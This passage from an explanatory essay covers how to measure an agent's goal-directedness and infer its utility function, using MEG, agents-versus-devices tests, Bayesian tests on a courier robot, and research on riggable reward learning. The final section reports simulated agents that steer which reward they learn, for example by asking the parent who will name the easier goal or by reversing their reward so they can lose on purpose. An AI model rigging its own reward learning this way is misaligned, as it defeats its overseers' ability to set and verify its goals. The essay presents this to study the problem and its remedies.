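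2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices, meaning that it gives them the highest average log-probability.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that random guessing would give them.

For one decision with n options, this gives

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln P(choice | β) − ln(1/n)

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function under test assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, because a utility gap of 2 then gives odds of 4 to 1. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

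MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. It is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a score of 0.19 means that each choice multiplies the odds by about 1.2 on average. Ten choices, eight of them towards the cheese, favour the goal-directed policy by 7 to 1, and a hundred in the same proportion favour it by more than 200 million to 1. Scores from short records are slightly too high, because the investigator picks β after seeing the choices. Even a mouse that chose at random would score above zero unless its choices split evenly.

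MEG gives a utility function and its opposite the same score. The definition allows β to be negative, and then the policy favours options with lower utility. If we reverse the mouse's utility function, so that it assigns −1 to getting the cheese, β = −ln 2 predicts the same 80% and the score is again 0.19. Equal scores make sense if the question is whether the behaviour is an accident, but they don't help an investigator who wants to know whether the mouse likes or hates cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random choice by the utility function in question.

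The highest-scoring utility function may also differ from the one the agent was optimising. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for goals one to four squares long. The policy scored 37.8 for its true reward function when the goal was one square long, but only 18.9 when it was four, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. A program that searched for the best-scoring utility function found one that scored 35.4 for the four-square policy. That policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true one did.

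MEG doesn't separate ends from means either. If the courier robot can affect its parcels only through the jolts they receive, some utility function over jolts will give it a score at least as high as any utility function over parcels does. The choice of variables matters even more when they include the agent's own actions. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions.

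*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a likelihood ratio more directly. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing policies at random. In small artificial environments, the policies with the highest ratios rarely stayed in one place, and they kept many other places within reach. Like MEG, this ratio can show that a policy probably serves some goal without showing which.

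### Agents, devices and physical structures

Random choice is a weak rival hypothesis, because many things behave in an orderly way without pursuing a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a stronger one. In their grid world, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. An "agent" heads for one balloon and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A "device" picks each move using only its last move and the kind of square in front of it, and it also makes occasional mistakes. The researchers start with even odds between the two groups. They then average the probability of the observed moves over all the agents' goals and error rates, and do the same for the devices.

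| Behaviour of the triangle | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The indirect route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to reach it by accident. The classification doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues point out that a Go program that merely reacts to the position on the board is still naturally described in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its internal settings.

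Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, doesn't assume that anyone has already separated the agent from its surroundings. He wanted to state preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences, precisely enough to apply it to a purely physical world. His world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. For any structure in the grid and any utility function u, he proposes

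P(u | structure) ∝ P(structure | u) × P(u)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. P(u) is a prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions.

An outcome counts for little under the formula if it would have been common anyway. For example, nearly everything increases entropy (roughly, disorder), but we don't usually say that everything wants to. Suppose a million structures are possible, and half of them increase entropy equally well while only ten build a nest. A designer who wanted entropy would pick any particular one of the 500,000 with a probability of 1 in 500,000, while a designer who wanted a nest would pick any particular nest-builder with a probability of 1 in 10. A structure that does both is therefore 50,000 times as probable if the goal was a nest as it is if the goal was entropy.

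Both methods use Bayes' theorem, but Orseau and colleagues ask whether a system has a goal at all, while Oesterheld asks which utility function a structure has. He handles stones and other aimless things by giving them a constant utility function, under which every outcome is equally good. His proposal is more general, but nobody can calculate it because it sums over all possible utility functions and uses an incomputable prior. It also requires a theory of what a rational designer would choose, and philosophers still disagree about that. Orseau and colleagues get usable numbers by considering only four goals and one family of devices, so the results depend heavily on those choices.

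### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They support this with several variations on the example of the mouse and its cheese.

In one example, the maze contains no cheese, so walking at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MEG gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, which would make every mouse equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which is right because the mouse's movements can't affect whether it gets cheese. The same applies to their example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

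A mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese might still search for it, and then the score of 0 would be misleading. An investigator would have to judge its behaviour by what it believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses agents relative to their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An investigator can settle many such questions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. In another example, a mouse sees a second mouse walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether the second mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.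 That limits what investigators can compute, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

Looking inside a system may not settle which utility function it has. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They attribute this to the many different ways networks can implement the same goal. But they tested only simple networks and raw weights, and Mazeika and colleagues had more success predicting utilities from the activations of large language models.

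The objection is strongest where the verdict depends on which hypotheses the investigator includes. Orseau and colleagues tested a triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The evidence favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one when the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal, but it favoured the agent explanation by an even larger factor when they allowed occasional changes of goal. Still, once each hypothesis assigns a probability to every move, all observers calculate the same likelihood ratio. They may disagree about the priors and about which hypotheses to consider, and new observations can still prove any of the hypotheses wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

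Those assumptions can be demanding. For example, Amin and Singh's procedure for identifying rewards requires an agent that maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

### Three explanations for the courier

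Suppose a courier robot takes the fast route on 80% of its runs and an investigator has three explanations:

- It values speed (prior probability 40%).
- It values intact parcels but thinks the careful route is closed (40%). It reloads an outdated map before each run, so its occasional careful runs don't correct the mistake.
- It acts from habit, whatever the routes lead to (20%).

Watching more runs won't change these probabilities, because all three explanations predict 80%. The earlier ratio of 4,096 to 1 in favour of speed doesn't apply here, because it was based on the assumption that a robot valuing parcels would know both routes were open.

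The investigator therefore starts telling the robot before each run that the careful route is open. This shouldn't affect a robot that values speed or acts from habit, but one that values parcels should now go fast on only 20% of runs. The robot goes fast on 4 runs out of 5. The probability of that sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.082, if the robot values speed or acts from habit, and 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.0013, if it values parcels. The likelihood ratio is 64 to 1 against the robot valuing parcels, but the odds between speed and habit stay at 2 to 1.

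To separate those two, she adds a wait to the fast route so that both routes take equally long, and makes sure the robot knows. As in the intention test, this removes a possible reason for the choice. A robot that values speed should now take each route half the time, one that values parcels should still take the fast route on 20% of runs, and one with a habit should still take it on 80%. The robot takes the fast route on 2 of 5 runs. The probability of that sequence of choices is 0.5⁵ = 0.031 if the robot values speed, 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.020 if it values parcels and 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.005 if it has a habit.

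Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities:

| Explanation | Before the tests | After the message | After equal travel times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 40% | 66.0% | 91.6% |
| Values parcels, thinks the route is closed | 40% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Habit | 20% | 33.0% | 7.5% |

The case against habit is still weak. If the robot had gone fast just once more in the second test, the probability of habit would have ended at 25% instead of 7.5%.

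### Choosing the next test

A test is more useful the more the rival explanations differ in the results they predict. An investigator can estimate this in advance by averaging the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the results she might get, as MEG does with random choice as the rival explanation. The table shows this average, assuming the robot values speed.

| Test | Evidence per run against parcels | Evidence per run against habit |
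|---|---|---|
| Watching | 0 | 0 |
| Saying that the careful route is open | 0.83 | 0 |
| Also making the routes equally quick | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Also making the careful route the quicker one | 0 | 0.83 |

The last row assumes that the careful route is now quicker by as much as the fast route used to be, so a robot that values speed should go fast on only 20% of runs. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the logarithms have to add up to about 4.6. Reaching that total against habit would take about 21 runs with equal travel times but only about 6 with the careful route quicker. The investigator would have done better to make the careful route quicker, since the message had already nearly ruled out parcels.

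### Observations that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of single runs is correct only if the runs are independent under a given explanation. Orseau and colleagues avoid this assumption by calculating the probability of each move given all the moves before it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the robot ignores messages about routes. A robot that values parcels would then go fast on 38% of runs on average (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%). If the investigator sees 40 fast runs out of 50 and treats each run as separate evidence, she will calculate a ratio of about 100 million to 1 against parcels. But the robot ignores either all the messages or none of them, so, as with the swapped map, the ratio is capped. It cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1, unless she checks whether the robot has updated its map.

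Similarly, if customers complain about broken parcels after the fast runs, their complaints add no evidence beyond what is in the log. Once she knows which route the robot took, a complaint is equally likely whether the robot values speed, thinks the careful route is closed or acts from habit.

### Explanations missing from the list

Bayes' theorem divides all the probability among the listed explanations, even if none of them is right. Orseau and colleagues' randomly moving triangle got a 92% probability of being a device because the only alternative listed was that it was an agent. The simple hypothesis that it picked each of the four directions with equal probability would have been favored over the device explanation by about 20 to 1.

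As a precaution, the investigator can reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose she gives it a prior of 10%, shrinks the other priors in proportion, and assumes that it makes every share of fast runs equally likely in each test. After both tests, its probability drops to about 5%, and speed ends at 87%. This drop doesn't rule out a specific explanation that she has overlooked, because a vague hypothesis spreads its predictions over many possible results and can score badly even when such an explanation would score well.

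For example, the robot may value both time and parcels. Suppose it values the time saved by the fast route at 2 and the damage to parcels at −1. With β = ln 4, it would go fast on 80% of runs normally and on 20% when the routes are equally quick. The actual results are only about 1.5 times as probable for a robot that values speed alone as for this one. If the investigator had given this fourth explanation the same prior as speed, speed would have ended at 57% and the fourth explanation at 38%. So the results behind the original 92% are strong evidence that the robot cares about time, but weak evidence that it cares about nothing else.

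### Evidence that the inquirer can steer

An inquirer who prefers one answer may be able to influence which answer she gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this problem in agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking rewards are easier to get.

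| What the child knows about its parents | What choosing a parent can change | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer in a particular case, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

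Learning is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with. In the last row, the child will ask its mother even if asking her lowers its reward by 1 whichever career it takes up, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. It accepts less reward under either reward function to end up with the one that is easier to satisfy. In the first row, the child learns something by asking, because the answer reveals a fact that was settled beforehand.

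Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents in a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. An agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting the money, because only her answer could make banking its official goal. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided them and went for the money, because it counted banking as half of its goal as long as it hadn't asked.

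Unriggable learning can also go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. If it can reverse the reward before the flip, so that it is rewarded when its side loses, it will do so, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The chance that a white win is the rewarded outcome is 50% either way, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent now tries to lose.

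Investigators can steer evidence in a similar way by choosing which results to report. Suppose the courier acts from habit, but the investigator wants to show that it values speed. With equal travel times, a batch of five runs has only a 6% chance of containing two fast runs or fewer. If she runs ten batches and reports only the one with the fewest fast runs, there is a 45% chance that the reported batch will have two or fewer. Anyone who treats it as an ordinary batch will overestimate the evidence against habit. An honest investigator may hope that a test will favour speed, but she can't expect it, on average, to raise her probability that the courier values speed. Before the second test, that probability was 66%. The probabilities she might have afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result, also averaged 66%.

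Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still ask the father, but his answer no longer changes its goal. In the grid, an agent that used this rule and knew its mother would say "banker" went straight to the money. But the rule has to be right from the start, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An investigator can take a similar precaution by writing down the tests, the number of runs and each explanation's predictions before she starts. If she thinks of a better test halfway through, she can add it, as long as she counts every run of both the original tests and the new one.
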